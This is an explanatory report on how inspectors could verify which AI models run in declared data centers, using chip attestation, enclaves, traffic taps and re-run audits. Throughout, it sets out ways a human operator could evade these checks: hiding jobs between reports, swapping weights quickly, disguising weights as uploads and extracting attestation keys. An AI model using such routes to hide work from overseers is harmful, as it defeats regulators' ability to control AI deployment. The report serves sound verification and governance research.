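# Verifying which AI models run in declared data centers

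## What inspectors need to establish

Verifying which AI models run in a data center means checking the operator's account of the site against evidence that the operator cannot easily fake. The operator may be a company, or a government acting through one. The inspector may work for a regulator, a rival state or an international agency. Before inspections start, the operator declares where the site is, how many chips it holds and which models it has permission to run. The inspector has to find out whether the chips also run any other models, such as one stolen from its developer, banned by an agreement or left off the declaration.

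Much of the thinking on verification comes from studies of possible international agreements. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political prospects of such an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others comply. They judge that rules on data centers could become verifiable within a few years, given serious effort. A national regulator faces the same problem when it permits some models and wants to know that a cloud company runs no others.

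### How a site serves a model

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training is the long computation that sets them. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress, describes weights as the part of a model that determines how it processes information and generates outputs. Anyone who has the file and suitable chips can run the model, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Running a trained model is called inference. During inference, a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the glossary's example, "unbelievable" may break into "un", "believe" and "able".

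The chips are accelerators, processors that carry out many calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs; Google's tensor processing units are another kind. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Peking University and the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, describes what happens when a request reaches an accelerator. In the "prefill" phase, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of its answer. In the "decoding" phase, each further pass adds one token, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The chip stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

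Processing one request at a time leaves much of a chip idle, so servers group requests into batches and run them through the model together. A busy chip therefore usually serves more than one customer at a time. Requests for different models cannot share a batch, because each batch goes through a single set of weights. A second model needs its own turns on the chip, or its own chips, and somewhere to store its weights. Xiang and colleagues note that a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most two models of 14 billion parameters (roughly, 14 billion weights) at a common level of precision.

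### Two ways to run a second model

Time-slicing lets jobs take turns on a chip. An operator could use it to run undeclared jobs between declared ones, log only the declared jobs, and still finish them on schedule.

Sharing a GPU by taking turns is not suspicious in itself. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a manual for administrators who share GPUs among many jobs, describes workloads that "interleave with one another" on a single GPU. Alibaba's system switches models between one token and the next and can serve up to seven models per GPU. In a trial deployment, it cut the number of GPUs serving a group of models from 1,192 to 213. Switching can take tens of seconds without optimization, but Xiang and colleagues removed 97% of that overhead. An operator who wanted to secretly run a second model between declared jobs would therefore find most of the engineering already published.

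GPUs that serve AI models can have spare capacity. In Alibaba's model marketplace, 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs once served only 1.35% of requests, and even popular models needed reserve capacity for sudden bursts. Work that fits into this spare capacity need not slow service for paying customers.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, distinguishes two ways to run a hidden job alongside a declared one. In time-sharing, the two jobs alternate in slots. In co-location, both stay loaded on the chip as separate processes, and the GPU's driver divides the time between them. For a hidden model, the two methods differ mainly in how much memory they need. Co-location needs room for both sets of weights at once, while time-sharing lets the operator load the second set from elsewhere in the machine when its turn comes. Kimpson tested hidden training rather than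 a hidden model that answers requests, but an operator could use either method for either purpose.

In workload substitution, the operator runs one model and reports another. Researchers have studied the commercial version because companies that sell access to models have a motive to save on chips. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, considers a provider that sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model while billing for the advertised one, a practice it calls "invisible in any single response". The substitute might be a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant, meaning a copy with weights changed by further training. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists all of these and adds that a provider may switch models unintentionally. Honest providers also make substitution harder to detect, because they run the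 same model with different settings, usually undocumented, that change its output.

Inspectors need evidence from the site itself. In the commercial case, the customer is the victim and has reason to complain, but the people who receive answers from an unauthorized model in a declared data center may know what they are getting and may have asked for it. Inspectors also cannot rely on posing as customers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, point out that tests of public products miss models that the operator never offers to the public, and that a dishonest operator might recognize a test by its wording or internet address and answer it with the authorized model.

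A hypothetical data center has 10,000 accelerators, and its operator declares that they serve only model A. In fact, 2% of the chip time goes to an unauthorized model B. That is equivalent to 200 accelerators running around the clock, but the work could also be spread evenly across all the chips, at about 29 minutes a day on each. B might run in the gaps between A's jobs and leave no entry in the log. Or B might answer some of the requests addressed to A, and the log would wrongly show that A had answered them.

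### Accurate records and complete records

Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's work into four subgoals. The first two are to verify that the operator declared its uses accurately, so that the claimed model did the claimed work (1A), and that this accurately described work complies with the rules (1B). The other two are to verify that known sites have no large undeclared uses (2A) and that there are no large undeclared sites (2B). At the invented site, compliance (1B) is easy to settle because A has permission and B does not. Accuracy (1A) and completeness (2A) are the difficult parts.

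Evidence that the operator's log is accurate is not evidence that it is complete. Suppose the inspectors draw a thousand answers at random from the log, run each request again on model A, and get a match every time. They then have good grounds to believe the entries. But if the operator also runs model B between A's jobs and leaves those runs out of the log, the inspectors could re-run every entry and still get a perfect result. A larger sample or a more exact re-run would not help, because neither can detect work that was never logged.

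A log can also be complete but inaccurate. Inspectors might establish that declared jobs account for every hour of chip time, while model B answers requests that the log attributes to model A. Baker and colleagues therefore use different tools to check accuracy and completeness. They check accuracy by re-running samples of declared work, and completeness by compute accounting, which compares the work declared with the chip time, power or other resources consumed.

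A set of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because an operator who wants to cheat will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues note that this rule of thumb ignores an operator who combines small violations under several subgoals. At the invented site, such an operator might hide 1% of chip time between jobs and disguise another 1% as A.

### Binding the operator to its records

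Verification fails if the operator can rewrite the log after learning which entries the inspectors want to see. Yet no operator will hand over full copies of the log or model A's weights in advance, because the log contains customers' text and the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The usual solution is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from any piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the fingerprint or construct different data with the same one. A hash handed over in advance therefore serves as a commitment. The operator keeps the data private but cannot give the inspector different data later without being found out.

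*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design based on this idea, and calls the operator the "prover" and the inspector the "verifier". Devices on the cables between the data center and the outside world compute hashes of all the data that passes, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later the inspector picks some of them, and the operator must bring the matching data to a secure facility, where trusted equipment examines it without showing it to the inspector. The operator can also commit to a model's weights. Once it has handed over the hash of A's weights, "model A" means one exact file, and a fine-tuned variant no longer qualifies.

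A commitment prevents a record from being changed later, but does not show that the record is true. A log that attributes model B's answers to model A can be hashed as easily as an accurate one, so someone still has to test the contents. If the operator selects the records, the commitments cover only the jobs it chose to declare, so they help verify accuracy but not completeness. Cankaya and colleagues can aim for completeness too because their device hashes all traffic on the cable, including exchanges the operator would rather leave out. They acknowledge that a tap on the building's outside links makes it hard to get the results of hidden work out, but does not directly stop the work itself.

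### What each check would have to notice

A data center that declares model A could also run an undeclared model B. Inspectors would need to find unrecorded work if B runs between jobs, or a false record if B answers requests logged as A's. Each of the main kinds of check would have to detect different evidence.

| Kind of check | B hidden between A's jobs | B answering in A's name |
|---|---|---|
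| Signed statements from the chips | A chip loaded B's weights, or worked for a time without accounting for itself | The chip that produced the answer held weights other than A's |
| Recorded traffic and re-runs | Requests or answers crossed the cable that match no declared job | Model A, given the recorded request, does not produce the recorded answer |
| Cryptographic proofs | An answer left the site with no proof attached | The operator cannot produce a valid proof that A's weights gave the answer |
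| Compute accounting | The site used more chip time, memory or power than the declared work needs | B used noticeably more or less computation than A would have |

Some of these traces are faint. If model B is about the same size as model A and the operator passes off B's answers as A's, compute accounting can detect almost no difference. A cryptographic proof can expose this substitution, but it covers only a computation that the operator chose to prove. Proofs therefore help with hidden work only if another device stops anything from leaving the site without a proof.

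The 2% share also makes this a demanding example. Baker and colleagues set out to verify "large-scale" uses, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and 200 accelerators fall well short of that. They expect external devices to suit cases where a small undeclared share is tolerable, and they warn that small deployments could fall within the error margins of power meters and similar sensors. Security features inside the chips, or network taps close enough to capture all the data that chips exchange, might detect uses that small. Whether inspectors need to detect them depends on what B can do, since Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous.

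### An operator who does not want to be caught

Probably no set of checks could guarantee that B never answers a single request. Cryptography offers a more modest standard. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* described an opponent between the two types cryptographers usually considered. A "semi-honest" party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, while a "malicious" party will do anything, and protection against it tends to be inefficient. A covert adversary will break the rules, but only if it expects to get away with it. Aumann and Lindell thought this fairly described much of business, political and diplomatic life, where a party that is caught loses its reputation.

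The guarantee depends on a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. If a party tries to cheat, the others detect it with a probability of at least ε. Some cheating can therefore succeed, but a party can weigh the known risk of detection against the possible gain. In a simple version of that calculation, a successful cheat gains G, while a detected one gains nothing and suffers a loss L. Cheating then has an expected loss when εL is greater than (1 − ε)G. The loss L must exceed the gain G if ε is one half, and must be more than nine times the gain if ε is one tenth.

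Aumann and Lindell also noted that ε, the probability of catching a cheating party, has to be measured over the occasions on which the party cheats. A party that cheats in 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of all runs, however good the detection. The same applies to the invented site, where 98% of the chip time involves no cheating. A check that finds nothing wrong with most of what it examines may be working perfectly or may be useless against B, and inspectors cannot tell which from the rate of clean results.

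Assuming a covert adversary helps inspectors because an operator who wants to use B every day has to avoid detection every day, and inspectors need to catch it only once. But the assumption fails for a government that is about to abandon the agreement anyway, or for an operator who expects to gain more from a few weeks of B than it would lose from any penalty. It also requires detection that others will believe. Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties announce cheating only when it took place, and physical measurements and imperfect re-runs cannot provide that kind of certainty.

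### The sites that inspectors know about

Everything so far assumes that every large site is on the inspectors' list. Establishing this is subgoal 2B, which Cankaya and colleagues place entirely outside the scope of their design. If the operator has a secret second data center, it can run B there, and even flawless checks at the declared site would not detect it.

The assumption also applies inside the declared site. Baker and colleagues count a cluster of chips concealed within a known data center as undeclared, just like one in an unreported building. If the invented site held 10,200 accelerators and the inspectors believed it held 10,000, the extra 200 could run B full time while the accounts for the rest balanced exactly. So the inspectors need a trustworthy count of the hardware before the finer checks are of much use. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory to their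 destruction, backed by whistleblowers and national intelligence services. This tracking becomes more urgent when inspections of declared sites succeed, because an operator who can no longer hide B among A's jobs has a stronger reason to build elsewhere.

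## The case for having chips attest to the model they run

Supporters of attestation argue that inspectors should collect evidence from the accelerator that answers a request, because it holds the model's weights in memory and does the computation. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its hardware and loaded software with a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. Devices outside the chip, such as power meters, provide only indirect evidence. Baker and colleagues expect that features built into the chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method they examined.

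Much of the technology is also already on sale. Chipmakers built attestation to assure companies that rent cloud computers that the cloud provider cannot read their data. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that inspectors could reuse this technology. When someone opens a chat app that uses attestation, the app requests a signed report from the server and checks it before sending any text. An inspector could request the same report from every server at a site. Because AI companies already build such services to sell privacy, Gloria Z thinks governments would have less need to force verification on them.

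### From a fused key to a signed report

The manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into each chip at the factory and certifies that key. The fused key then certifies the keys that sign the chip's attestation reports, so anyone can follow the certificates from a signature back to the manufacturer.

When a machine starts, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It loads the next piece of software, which loads the one after that, up to the operating system. Before each piece runs, the machine computes that piece's hash, which engineers call a measurement, and combines it with the value in a protected register. If the register holds the value R and the next piece of software is s, the new value is H(R, H(s)), where H is the hash function. The final value depends on every piece and on their order, so software that loads later can add to the register but cannot restore an earlier value.

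To request a report, an inspector sends the machine a random number. The machine returns the measurements, the versions of its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) and the random number, all under one signature. The number stops the operator from replaying an old report. The inspector then traces the certificates to the manufacturer and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. On a server that combines an Intel processor with NVIDIA GPUs, two independent services do the checking, one from each company, according to Intel. NVIDIA's service compares the GPU's evidence with stored "golden measurements".

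These measurements would be of little use if the operator could change the software afterward. The software therefore runs in a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, an isolated part of a processor whose memory even the machine's administrator cannot read or secretly alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's B200. The main processor runs a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and the hardware encrypts everything that passes between it and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for that link only after the reports pass their checks.

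None of this identifies a model, because NVIDIA's list of what a GPU's report covers does not include weights. The list consists of hardware settings, firmware, the state of the hardware at start-up, some settings during operation, parts of the driver and certain signed proprietary data. At the invented site, a GPU would give the same valid report whether it was about to load the authorized model A or the unauthorized model B.

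### Tying the weights to the answer

The weights of a large model usually reach the enclave after the start-up measurements are complete, so those measurements don't cover them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from enclaves, works around this by measuring both a hash of the weights that the machine should load and the code that will check them. To make the hash, Tinfoil divides the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in a tree until a single "root" hash remains. Whenever the machine reads a block from disk, the core of the operating system checks that block against the root.

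According to Tinfoil's documentation, the processor first measures the firmware and operating system. The boot program then checks the configuration file against a hash in the report, and the system checks the weights before the service starts. If the report contains A's root hash and the approved checking code, that service should not have been able to load B from the same disk.

This connects the weights to a machine, but connecting them to a particular answer requires another signature. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking that the model answering a user is the one that passed a safety test. An auditor sends encrypted test questions and code to an enclave, and the model's owner sends the encrypted weights. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of all these inputs to the score. When a user later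 sends a prompt, another enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the record. Otherwise it returns the answer with a signature that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score.

If every entry in an operator's log had such a signature, that would be strong evidence that the log was accurate, though not that it was complete.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, on Amazon's enclaves, which ran on ordinary processors without a GPU. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens per second, while the uncompressed model produced 202 on a GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave roughly doubled it.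 Newer enclaves can include a GPU and have far less overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1–3% for well-configured B200s, though they did not measure the overhead of attestation itself.

### When the weights change

A hash identifies one exact file, so even a minor correction to model A produces weights that no longer match the approved hash. Inspectors would have to either approve every update before it went into service or accept proof that the new file was made from the old one by a permitted step.

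Schnabl and colleagues built a proof of this kind for quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. An enclave receives the original weights, hashes them, quantizes them, and hashes the result. It then signs a statement that the second file came from the first. An inspector who has approved the original can recognize the quantized version without seeing either file. The same method could cover fine-tuning, but the inspector would have to decide how much training a model can undergo and still count as A. Even quantization can change a model's performance. The quantized Llama scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the original. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in.

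The rule for computing the hash also needs care. Gloria Z warns that an operator could construct two quite different models with the same hash, without breaking the hash function, if the rule leaves the order of the weights open, perhaps to hide the model's design, or applies the hash too early in the loading process.

Attestation is also harder for large models because they don't fit on one accelerator. The operator divides the weights among several chips, which exchange intermediate results many times for each token. Inspectors need a report from every chip, a hash for every part of the model, and evidence that the chips exchanged data only with each other. Early designs didn't address this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), for example, treats the accelerator as a single device and excludes the links between accelerators from its scope.

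By 2026 the hardware had partly caught up. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) tested NVIDIA's B300, on which a customer can rent a protected group of one, two, four or eight GPUs joined by fast switches. The customer can check reports from the processor and each GPU in the group, and can see which GPUs the links connect. But the customer cannot verify the software that set up the group or the routing tables that determine where data can travel between GPUs. The host controls both, and in an inspection the host is the operator under suspicion.

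NVIDIA is extending attestation to these other parts. Its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the company's newest switch chip and several kinds of network card. NVIDIA also advertises its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as protected by confidential computing throughout. A switch that can report its own firmware supplies some of the evidence Yin and Wang found missing, but inspectors would also want its routing tables.

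### From one enclave to a whole site

Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote their design to protect the weights from the cloud provider and the customer's text from everyone else. The enclave starts with a "loader" program that contains no secrets. The loader fetches the encrypted weights and sends the enclave's signed report to a separate service that holds the decryption key. That service checks the report and then releases the key in a form that only this enclave can use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want all parties to be able to read the loader's source code, because a hash identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. Each party can then build the program from the source code and confirm that it matches the one in use.

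An inspector could adopt most of this design, but the report would have to include the hash of the weights as well as the measurement of the loader, because the same loader can run both A and B. The key service's log would also be useful, since it lists every time an enclave unlocked a model. However, the model's owner normally runs that service, and an operator who had stolen an unencrypted copy of B could run it without contacting the service.

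*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne 2025), a talk for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes extending attestation to the whole data center. In existing products, GPUs, processors and network chips each report on themselves. Aarne would combine these reports and add verifiable records of who entered the building, along with tamper-evident cameras whose footage outsiders could view. The operator could then continuously prove to a regulator that it was following the rules. Aarne thinks standards are lacking as much as technology, since neither a law nor an agreement can require a feature that nobody has precisely defined.

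Baker and colleagues describe how the chips' own software might also record undeclared work. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. If it were permanently on, and the approved software wrote a signed certificate for every job, the operator could neither run a job without creating a record nor delete the record later. That would address both the accuracy and the completeness of the log. The software would still have to recognize a model that the operator had disguised, for example by storing its weights in an unusual form, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

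Some proposals would have chips restrict work as well as report on it. Under "offline licensing", a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed license, which inspectors issue only if the chip's certificates are in order. Related proposals, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), put the checks in a separate device next to the chip. Early versions enclosed a whole server in a tamper-proof case and locked it to approved uses. Unlike reports, locks would also work in a secret data center that no inspector visits, because its chips would soon be almost useless without licenses.

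A government might refuse to install them for the same reason. Whoever issues the licenses could switch off another country's computing in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Alternatively, the operator could issue its own licenses from a few known chips while inspectors watched what those chips sent. The inspectors would then know about every license but could not withhold one.

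### What a valid report leaves open

Baker and colleagues have in mind a permanent, site-wide record, but any attestation report available in 2026 covers only one enclave, at the time someone requests it. Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting to one deployment and monitoring a whole chip a "gaping hole" in the plan. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines, can start a second virtual machine beside the first and run another model in it. Each machine would be a genuine enclave, and neither could detect the other.

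The isolation that protects customers also hides model B. Yin and Wang ran two protected groups side by side, each with two GPUs, and each group could see only its own GPUs. At the hypothetical site, 9,800 accelerators could correctly report running model A while B ran on the other 200, which the inspectors had never asked about.

Collecting reports from all 10,000 chips would help, but only while the reports stay accurate. Yin and Wang loaded the weights of a model with 120 billion parameters into a protected GPU in 8.4 seconds, down from 287 seconds before they improved the loader. The operator could show inspectors a valid report for A, shut A down, run B for the day's 29 minutes and start A again. All of this could happen between hourly reports, which might miss it entirely if the operator knew when to expect them.

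The signed hash only identifies a file that the enclave loaded, but inspectors need to know which computation produced the answers. Gloria Z gives the example of a chatbot that runs unaltered in an enclave but sends every prompt to a language model elsewhere. An enclave that held A's weights could likewise forward requests to B and sign whatever came back, if its approved code allowed it. The security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's private AI service, stressed that some settings could change how the software behaved without changing its measurement. Someone must therefore read the code and make sure that the measurement covers everything that could affect which model answers. Even a complete measurement no longer describes what is running if attackers take over the operating system after start-up.

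*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an attestation report does not include the machine's location. Inspectors therefore need to establish separately that the chip that produced the report is in the declared data center.

### Depending on the manufacturer

All of these checks assume that only a genuine chip can sign a report. According to Gloria Z, anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid report for any software without having the chip. NVIDIA issues the certificates for its GPUs and also hosts the approved values that inspectors would compare the measurements with. Inspectors would therefore have to trust NVIDIA, the operator's supplier, instead of the operator.

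Commercial enclaves mainly defend against a dishonest administrator working through software, but in an inspection the suspect owns the machines and can open them in private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design relies on the service provider to guarantee that nobody has compromised the key at the root of the system, and at the invented site that provider is the operator under inspection. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that researchers with physical access to servers had extracted attestation keys, which would let an operator pass the checks while running AI jobs without the protections.

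Flaws in this kind of hardware are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technology. They also note that leading AI chips lack a region used only for security functions, which would be easier to protect than the whole chip. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but others are permanent. Baker and colleagues doubt that current or next-generation chips will be robust enough. Gloria Z agrees that current enclaves are too vulnerable for a treaty but thinks most of the weaknesses can be fixed with years of testing and more openness from manufacturers. The exception is the manufacturer's control of the keys, a problem that Gloria Z says still has no settled solution.

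### A chip that rival states could both accept

Suppose the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's data centers. American inspectors examining Huawei chips would have to trust that the Chinese government could not get forged reports from Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would need the same assurance about NVIDIA and the US government. The operators would be suspicious too. A Chinese company using American chips might fear that the monitoring feature also copied its model's weights or could shut down its servers.

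The two governments might try to design a security chip together. Cankaya, whose team proposed the devices that hash a data center's traffic, advises against counting on this and points to nuclear arms control. Inspectors of nuclear warheads need instruments that both sides trust, because the owner will not reveal the weapon's design and the inspector will not accept the owner's word. Researchers have worked on such electronics for about three decades, and in Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. No accepted method can prove that an electronic device contains no hidden weakness. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged.

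This history is a serious objection to relying on attestation between rivals. An AI accelerator is far more complex than the devices that arms-control researchers struggled to certify, and it changes every year or two. But the record does not prove that the task is impossible, and Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that states could disclose their designs, scan samples of finished chips and compare the two, though they list a reliable method of comparison among the research still to do. Gloria Z points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security components, some of which are already in commercial products. Both sides can look for flaws in a published design, but they can't tell from the design whether the factory followed it.

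Cankaya would avoid the problem by having each side check the other with equipment that it trusts, connected to the data center's cables. Baker and colleagues also favor separate devices for the near term, because engineers can build them for security alone and add them to existing chips. They still include on-chip checks as one of six layers of verification, so a forged report would also have to match the evidence from the other layers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest adding redundancy within attestation itself by running the same check on enclaves from several manufacturers and letting each party decide which signature to believe. However, the secret weights would then enter every enclave, and a single compromised one could leak them.

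Supporters say inspectors could also address the problem of timing by demanding reports continually and at unpredictable moments. Gloria Z describes a further test, in which the inspector asks for a calculation that a GPU can finish in time only if the claimed weights are already in its memory. An operator who had just replaced A with B would fail. The test is weaker if memory can hold both models, because A could stay loaded while the operator ran B.

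Attestation has better prospects between allies, or between a company and its own regulator. A regulator and a cloud company may both be content to trust NVIDIA, and the company probably couldn't make NVIDIA forge a report. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used enclaves to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. In June, Tinfoil (2026) described a "clean room" for similar tests, developed with a researcher at the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the questions, and only the results leave the enclave.

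In those tests, both parties wanted a particular job to run and needed proof that it had. A regulator looking for model B needs evidence about jobs the company would rather not disclose. The regulator would have to require reports from all 10,000 accelerators and decide what to do about those that sent none, since some would have broken down and others might be running B.

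## The case for recording traffic and re-running samples

Inspectors could collect their evidence from the cables, without having to trust the AI chips. A model's answer has to leave the building to reach a customer, usually over one of a few optical fibers. Inspectors who hold hashes of that traffic can later make the operator explain randomly chosen pieces of it, some of which may contain answers from the unauthorized model B.

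Cankaya sets out a detailed plan of this kind in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Cankaya wants equipment, built from parts already on the market, that technicians could add to existing data centers within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya published the plan as a draft to invite criticism, and nobody has built the whole system.

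### The records that data centers already keep

Data centers already log a good deal about their own work. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what cloud providers record, based on privacy policies, public documents and interviews. Providers know which customer rented which machines and for how many hours, because they bill for it. They track power consumption and the traffic between machines to find faults. Some also track how busy each accelerator's cores and memory are. Providers do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code, data or model, and they deliberately design their services that way.

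These records can show how much computing a customer used, and often what kind of work it was. Researchers trained classifiers on a public set of more than 3,000 accelerator jobs from MIT, and the classifiers distinguished ten types of model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would carry over to a commercial site. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job, though this would probably slow it down. Even an accurate classifier of this kind would identify only the type of model. If B has the same design as A, their logs will look much the same, and Heim and colleagues conclude that providers cannot currently verify which model a customer has deployed without looking at its code or data.

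They mainly consider a cloud provider that checks on its customers. A customer can hardly alter the billing records, because the provider writes them. But many leading AI companies run their own data centers or have close ties to the company that does. The party under suspicion then writes the whole log, and could leave out B's 29 minutes a day and adjust the power readings to match. Hashing the log would only prevent later changes to the false version. Inspectors therefore need at least one record that the operator can neither write nor edit.

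### One request, from the cable to the verdict

A network tap can supply that record by copying the traffic on a cable without altering it. Stock exchanges already depend on these devices. Deutsche Börse installed 60 of them in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading traffic, which European financial rules require it to document.

Suppose a customer sends a question to model A at the hypothetical site. In Cankaya's design, the question enters a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators, through a cable with a tap on it, and the answer leaves through the same cable. The tap copies a single stream of bytes in which the question and answer are mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands. It divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units of data that networks send, and computes a hash of each group.

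The tap sends the hashes to the inspector over a fiber that also delivers an identical copy to the operator. The operator computes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares the two sets to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. Both sides record when each hash arrives. The tap doesn't add timestamps itself, because a rigged tap could hide information in their last digits.

The operator stores the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of traffic was. One entry might match a run of hashes to the answer to a particular request, and the next might match the following run to a file download. Inspectors use the manifest to decide what to ask about. They do not have to trust it, because the audit tests whether its entries are true.

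The packets covered by one hash rarely match those of a single job. Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. If an inspector picks the first hash, the operator must therefore produce both prompts. Larger groups of packets mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat when checking each one. If there were only one hash per month, checking it would mean re-running a month of work.

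Some time later, the inspector picks a few hashes at random and sends them into an auditing environment, a sealed room of computers inside the facility. The operator has to supply the original traffic, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together. Machines belonging to each party then work through the same steps separately:

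1. They hash the supplied traffic and confirm that it matches what the tap recorded.
2. They reassemble the packets into questions, answers and files, and compare these with the manifest.
3. They run the question through the declared model again and compare the result with the recorded answer. Whether this can expose a close substitute for A depends on how exactly they can repeat the original arithmetic.
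4. They check that the model is one the site has permission to run.

A verdict leaves the room only if the machines agree. It can be as short as a list of the hashes that the inspector asked about, and if something is wrong, it can include the hashes of the suspicious data. An operator who cannot produce the traffic, or produces traffic with a different hash, fails the audit outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and the parties have to investigate. They also have to investigate if the machines disagree with one another.

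The audit also tests whether the log is complete. If B answers customers between A's jobs, the tap hashes those answers too. The operator cannot leave them out of the manifest, because the inspector already has the hashes and can ask what they cover. If the operator lists them as A's answers, a re-run of A should produce different text. If it lists them as a backup file, it has to show which declared job produced a file with exactly those contents.

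For re-running samples to work, the site's outgoing traffic has to follow from its incoming traffic and declared work. Cankaya would require this of almost all outgoing traffic. That is a strict rule for a working data center, because administrators log in and out and machines report their temperatures and fan speeds, which nobody can recompute afterward. The operator would have to send fewer such reports, in fixed formats, and the parties would need to agree on a limit for unexplained traffic.

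Inspectors can also re-examine recorded traffic as their software improves, so they may later detect cheating that the first audit missed.

### Where to put the taps

The choice of cable determines how much the taps cost and what they miss. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Cankaya last updated in April 2026, compares the options. The costs below cover only parts, not the guards and inspections that would stop an operator from running a cable around the tap.

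| Position of the tap | What it records | What it misses | Estimated cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's outer link | Everything that enters or leaves the building by cable | All traffic inside the building | About 0.01% of the data center |
| The boundary of a pod | Requests, answers and files that enter or leave the pod | Exchanges between chips in the same pod | Well under 1% of the pod |
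| The storage network | Which weights and data the chips load, and when | Extra use of a model that is already loaded | 0.3–0.5% of the data center |
| Links between accelerators | Samples of the intermediate results that chips exchange | Traffic that stays within a rack or a tightly linked group | 0.2–1.5% of the data center |

The outer link is cheap to monitor because text takes up little bandwidth. Cankaya estimates that a pod of 256 GPUs working at full capacity produces 385,000 tokens per second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes, including the formatting that software usually adds, so the pod's output is 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. At the same rate, the hypothetical site's 10,000 accelerators would send about 30 gigabits per second, which one commercial tap could handle. Cankaya had no data on what real AI data centers send and receive, so the estimate for a site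 with 200,000 GPUs assumes 100 times as much traffic as this method predicts. The parts would still cost only $885,000, while xAI's Colossus 1, the site used for comparison, cost about $9.3 billion.

A tap on the outer link would record B's answers but could easily miss B's arrival, because the operator could disguise B's weights as one of the large files that customers upload all the time. The operator could then copy the weights from pod to pod without sending anything past the tap. Taps around each pod would record every such copy, and a file as large as a model would be hard to explain in any of the about 40 pods the hypothetical site would need. The weights might already be on a disk inside a pod when the taps are installed, so Cankaya also suggests filling the pod's memory and disks with random data to erase anything already there. This would take tens of minutes for the memory and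 hours for the disks.

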